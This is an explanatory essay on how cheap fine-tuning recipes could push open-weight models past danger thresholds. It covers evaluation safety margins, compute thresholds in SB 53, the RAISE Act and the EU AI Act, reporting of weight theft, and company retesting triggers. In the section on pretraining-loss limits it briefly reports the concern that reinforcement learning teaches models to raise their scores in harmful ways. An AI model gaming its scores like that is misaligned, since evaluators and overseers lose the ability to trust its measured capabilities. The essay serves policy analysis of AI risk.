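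There is no agreed way to set the margin, but past gains give a rough idea. The compute-equivalent gain is one possible unit, though danger lines are more likely to be scores on a test. Percentage-point gains shrink near the top of a test, so it is better to work with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

later odds = odds today × *G*

*G* is the factor by which later recipes multiply a model's odds of a correct answer. The Qwen model's score in mathematics rose from 26.7% to 72.6%, which raised its odds from 0.36 to 2.65, so *G* was 7.3. On the GPQA science questions, its score rose from 49.0% to 62.1%, so *G* was only 1.7.

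The table applies both factors to a model that takes a test of some dangerous skill, with an invented danger line at 50%.

| Score today (%) | After a gain like Qwen's in science (%) | After a gain like Qwen's in mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 45 |
| 20 | 30 | 65 |
| 30 | 42 | 76 |
| 40 | 53 | 83 |

To stay below the threshold, the model would have to score under 37% today if it later gained as much as in the science case, or under 12% if it gained as much as in the mathematics case. The choice of past case therefore matters far more than a few points of error in the test.

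The larger factor is probably too cautious for a model that an evaluator has already fine-tuned. The Qwen scores start from the model as released, so they include gains that a good evaluator could have found at the time. They also span the arrival of reasoning models, and a model that already reasons at length can't make that change again. In the gpt-oss study, the extra methods added at most four points in cybersecurity, which would be a *G* of about 1.3 for a model at 20%. But that figure covers only methods that OpenAI knew in 2025, and a margin has to allow for methods that nobody knows yet.

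Another reason not to set the margin too low is that developers can later fine-tune a released model on the outputs of stronger models. DeepSeek fine-tuned the Qwen model on solutions from R1, which didn't exist when Alibaba released the Qwen model. Today's open-weight models could learn from next year's models in the same way.

Researchers could get better estimates by repeating the Qwen comparison for many older models. They would fine-tune each model once using only methods published before its release and once using the best methods from the following year, then calculate *G* for each dangerous skill. They could then set the margin to cover, say, 90% of past cases. Even with data from many models, the margin would be too small for a rare discovery like the one that led to reasoning models if the years studied included nothing similar.

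Small changes in how evaluators run a test also affect the result. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on mathematics when CAISI tested it without a prompt format that Z.ai recommended. Any margin therefore has to cover ordinary mistakes in getting a model's best performance, as well as new discoveries.

It is harder to decide how long the margin needs to last. Released weights stay available indefinitely, but an old model adds little danger once a better one is free to download. An evaluator who cares only about the extra danger from each release might look just a year or so ahead. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on that comparison alone, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single large step. If each new model scored four points above the best one already available, five releases would raise the score from 30% to the danger line of 50%, even though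 each would pass a test that only compared it with the previous model.

A fixed line with a wide margin would prevent this, but it would also stop some releases that would never have become dangerous. Setting different margins for different skills would stop fewer of them. Hacking may need a wide margin, because a program can check whether an attack worked. Skills that depend on specialist knowledge may need a narrower one, if evaluators test the model with a search tool.

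Evaluators can also retest published weights whenever an important new fine-tuning recipe appears. If they found a dangerous capability, software maintainers, hospitals and governments would have some time to prepare.

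## Would laws and company safety rules catch such a jump?

The main laws on advanced AI cover models based on how much computation was used to train them. Copying a weight file takes no training, and following a fine-tuning recipe may take very little, so either could make somebody far more capable without bringing them under these laws. The laws apply more easily to the company that trained the original model, if its training run was large enough.

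### Counting operations

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier models", defined as those that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Developers of these models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same computing threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". GPT-4, at about 2 × 10²⁵, would have been over the European threshold but well under the American ones.

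Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended this approach in 2024 as a first filter. Developers would test every model above the threshold, and governments would restrict only the models that proved dangerous. Without a filter, start-ups would have to pay for expensive tests on thousands of models very unlikely to be dangerous. Other measures that could serve as filters, such as the number of users, are often known only after release.

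The argument assumes that the most capable models are also the ones that took the most computation. The article acknowledged that reasoning models such as o1 might weaken that link, and suggested also covering any model about as capable as those above the threshold. That would include a model that a cheap recipe had greatly improved, but somebody would have to test the model to know, and a threshold is meant to avoid that expense. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, California's expert report of June 2025 recommended considering a model's abilities, reach and risks as well as computation. SB 53 nevertheless kept computation as the main criterion.

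### Frontier models below the threshold

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reader replied there that the largest models could still be above the 10²⁶ threshold.

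Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains to better algorithms. A developer might even be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ operations, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心.

The best open-weight models may also be below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each weight the model uses. By that rule, DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion weights per token, would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold, more than ten times as many as V3's pretraining used, but only 16 trillion to reach the EU's. These estimates leave out reinforcement learning, but K3 is probably above the EU's threshold and below California's.

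Anthropic has recommended lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵ since June 2026. Co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he thinks it trains more efficiently, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold of 10²⁵ could burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put this at about a hundredth of the computation used for leading models. Kaplan's figures, which came out four days after Sacks spoke, show a much smaller difference for many Claude models. Lawmakers could also spare small companies by keeping a revenue test.

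A lower threshold would still go out of date. If the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, it falls tenfold in 20 to 27 months. At that rate, by early 2029 developers could use 10²⁵ operations to reach the performance that takes 10²⁶ today.

### A recipe that costs a thousandth as much

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. An outside group then greatly improves it with a recipe that takes a thousandth as much computation, or 2 × 10²³ operations.

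Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, somebody who modifies a model generally becomes its provider, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. In this case the threshold would be about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, 333 times what the group used. If the group doesn't know how much computation the original training took, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ operations, still about 17 times what the group used. Even DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, which was large for a recipe, used only 3.6% as much GPU time as the training of V3.

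Under SB 53, a model's computation includes both its original training and fine-tuning, so the improved model has a total of 2.002 × 10²⁶ operations and remains a frontier model. But the law's duties fall on people who have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train such a model, and the outside group has used a five-hundredth of that amount.

The result is different if the original developer applies the recipe. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a report on the model's abilities, limits and safety tests before releasing a "substantially modified" frontier model. The law sets no numerical threshold for "substantially", so a recipe that takes little compute but has a big effect could qualify. The table also shows what happens if the original model took only 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, as some of the 2026 Claude models may have.

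| Who applies the recipe | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer, model above 10²⁶ | Existing duties continue | New report if the change is substantial |
| Original developer, model at 5 × 10²⁵ | Existing duties continue | Model not covered |
| Outside group, either model | Group is not a provider | Group is not covered |

A recipe of this size could push a model over California's threshold only if the model was already within about 0.1% of it.

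New York's RAISE Act probably treats fine-tuning in much the same way, because later amendments brought it closer to SB 53. The version the legislature first passed, in 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but only if the computing cost more than $5 million. Stanford's Alpaca, which cost less than $600, would have fallen far below that threshold.

The European Commission has one power that could apply to a jump that took little compute. It can designate a model as a systemic risk because of what the model can do, even if its training used fewer than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. But somebody would first have to notice the improvement and tell the Commission.

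### Would anyone have to report a theft?

A thief who copies a weight file has not trained anything, so these laws would depend on the company that was robbed to report the theft. SB 53 counts unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company that discovers a theft before anyone is hurt doesn't have to report it under that rule. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law's bar for reporting incidents as high.

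The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is stricter. Signatories must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. But a careful thief may leave no sign, and neither law requires anyone to report the leak of a training method that an employee has memorised.

In November 2026 California published recommendations that would close some of these gaps. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would have to report more kinds of incident, with critical ones due within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill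 switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The state could also order an emergency shutdown, which would work for a model on a company's own servers but not for copies on other people's. None of this is law yet, and legislators don't return to Sacramento until 7 December.

Testing during development matters because a jump could happen inside a company months before it releases anything. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The top score among Anthropic's internal models on the company's capability index, the AECI, rose from 175.8 in August 2026 to 186.3 in November. That gain would have taken about nine months at the company's rate of progress before Mythos Preview, so capabilities can change a lot between two quarterly reports.

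### Measuring the model instead

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using a different measure, pretraining loss, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any post-training, and lower is better. Under his proposal, companies would agree on limits based partly on this loss, and wait to cross each one until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models.

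This would detect a better pretraining method, even one that used little computation, but it would miss most fine-tuning recipes. The table gives figures Kaplan published in reply, as reported by IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

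Reinforcement learning made o1 and o3 far more capable than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to raise their scores in harmful ways.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model, checks on how much AI is speeding up research, and outside evaluators working inside the companies. Tests of the finished model would show the effect of a recipe, but they can't show what somebody has done to a private copy.

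### What companies promise about retesting

The state laws rely heavily on developers' own safety frameworks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls this kind of transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Transparency works only if the frameworks contain promises that outsiders can check.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Many of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. The scores measure what companies had written down, so a company might do more in practice.

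Some early frameworks gave quite specific rules for when to retest, based on "effective compute". This measure counts better methods as if they were extra computation, much like the compute-equivalent gain. The table compares these frameworks with later versions.

| Company | Early trigger for new tests | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Effective compute doubles, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (2023) | An update brings an unexpectedly significant gain (2025) |
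| Google DeepMind | Effective compute rises sixfold, or three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | New abilities or a material gain in performance (2025) |
| Anthropic | Effective compute rises fourfold, or six months of fine-tuning and elicitation progress (2024) | Risk reports every three to six months (2026) |
| Meta | No fixed trigger (2025) | – |

The companies' early triggers for new tests were better than the laws are at catching recipes that use little computation. The 500-byte add-on improved a small Qwen model's mathematics test results about as much as 4.3 times the pretraining computation would have. A recipe that improved a dangerous skill by as much would have met OpenAI's and Anthropic's triggers. It would have missed Google DeepMind's sixfold trigger, but the three-month rule would have led to new tests soon afterwards. The later wording gives companies more room to decide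 whether a gain is big enough to require new tests.

Testing more often helps only if a company also allows for capability gains between tests. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework did this with alert levels, which a model is expected to reach before it becomes dangerous. The EU's code asks signatories for a safety margin to cover gains after the assessment.

The law may not enforce the promises in a company's main policy. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own scaling policy, and the blogger thezvi takes this as a sign that companies will prepare one document for the law and another for real use. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as breaking a framework under SB 53, although each violation can cost up to $1 million.

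### Should governments restrict open weights?

Neither a company's framework nor an emergency order can control published weights, so some people want governments to restrict the release itself.

More than 70 signatories, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, backed the July 2026 letter against such a ban. CBS News reports that they acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They also said that open weights let more people find and fix flaws. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied a few days later, disputing the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards and writing that "the opposite" seemed at least as likely. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and NVIDIA sells the chips used to run open ones.

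The letter's argument is most convincing for computer security, where a defender who finds a flaw can fix it for everyone. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because protection against a new virus can't be sent out like a software update.

thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, argues that lawmakers have to choose. A law can't both let anyone publish any open model they like and prevent catastrophic misuse of those models. The post discusses the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would turn much of the SB 53 approach into federal law. Its full licensing rules would apply only to developers with very large revenues and AI spending. An early critic accepted that the bill would not end open-source AI, but opposed it because a regulator could later move the thresholds.

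An American ban on publishing weights would not have stopped the Chinese company Moonshot AI from releasing Kimi K3. A ban might keep the strongest American models out of circulation until foreign developers caught up, which could take only months.

A narrower rule would allow a release only if evaluators had fine-tuned the model for dangerous skills and its performance had stayed well below a set limit. This would not block most open-weight models, and it would directly address the danger of a cheap fine-tuning recipe. It would also require far more testing than most developers of open-weight models do now.
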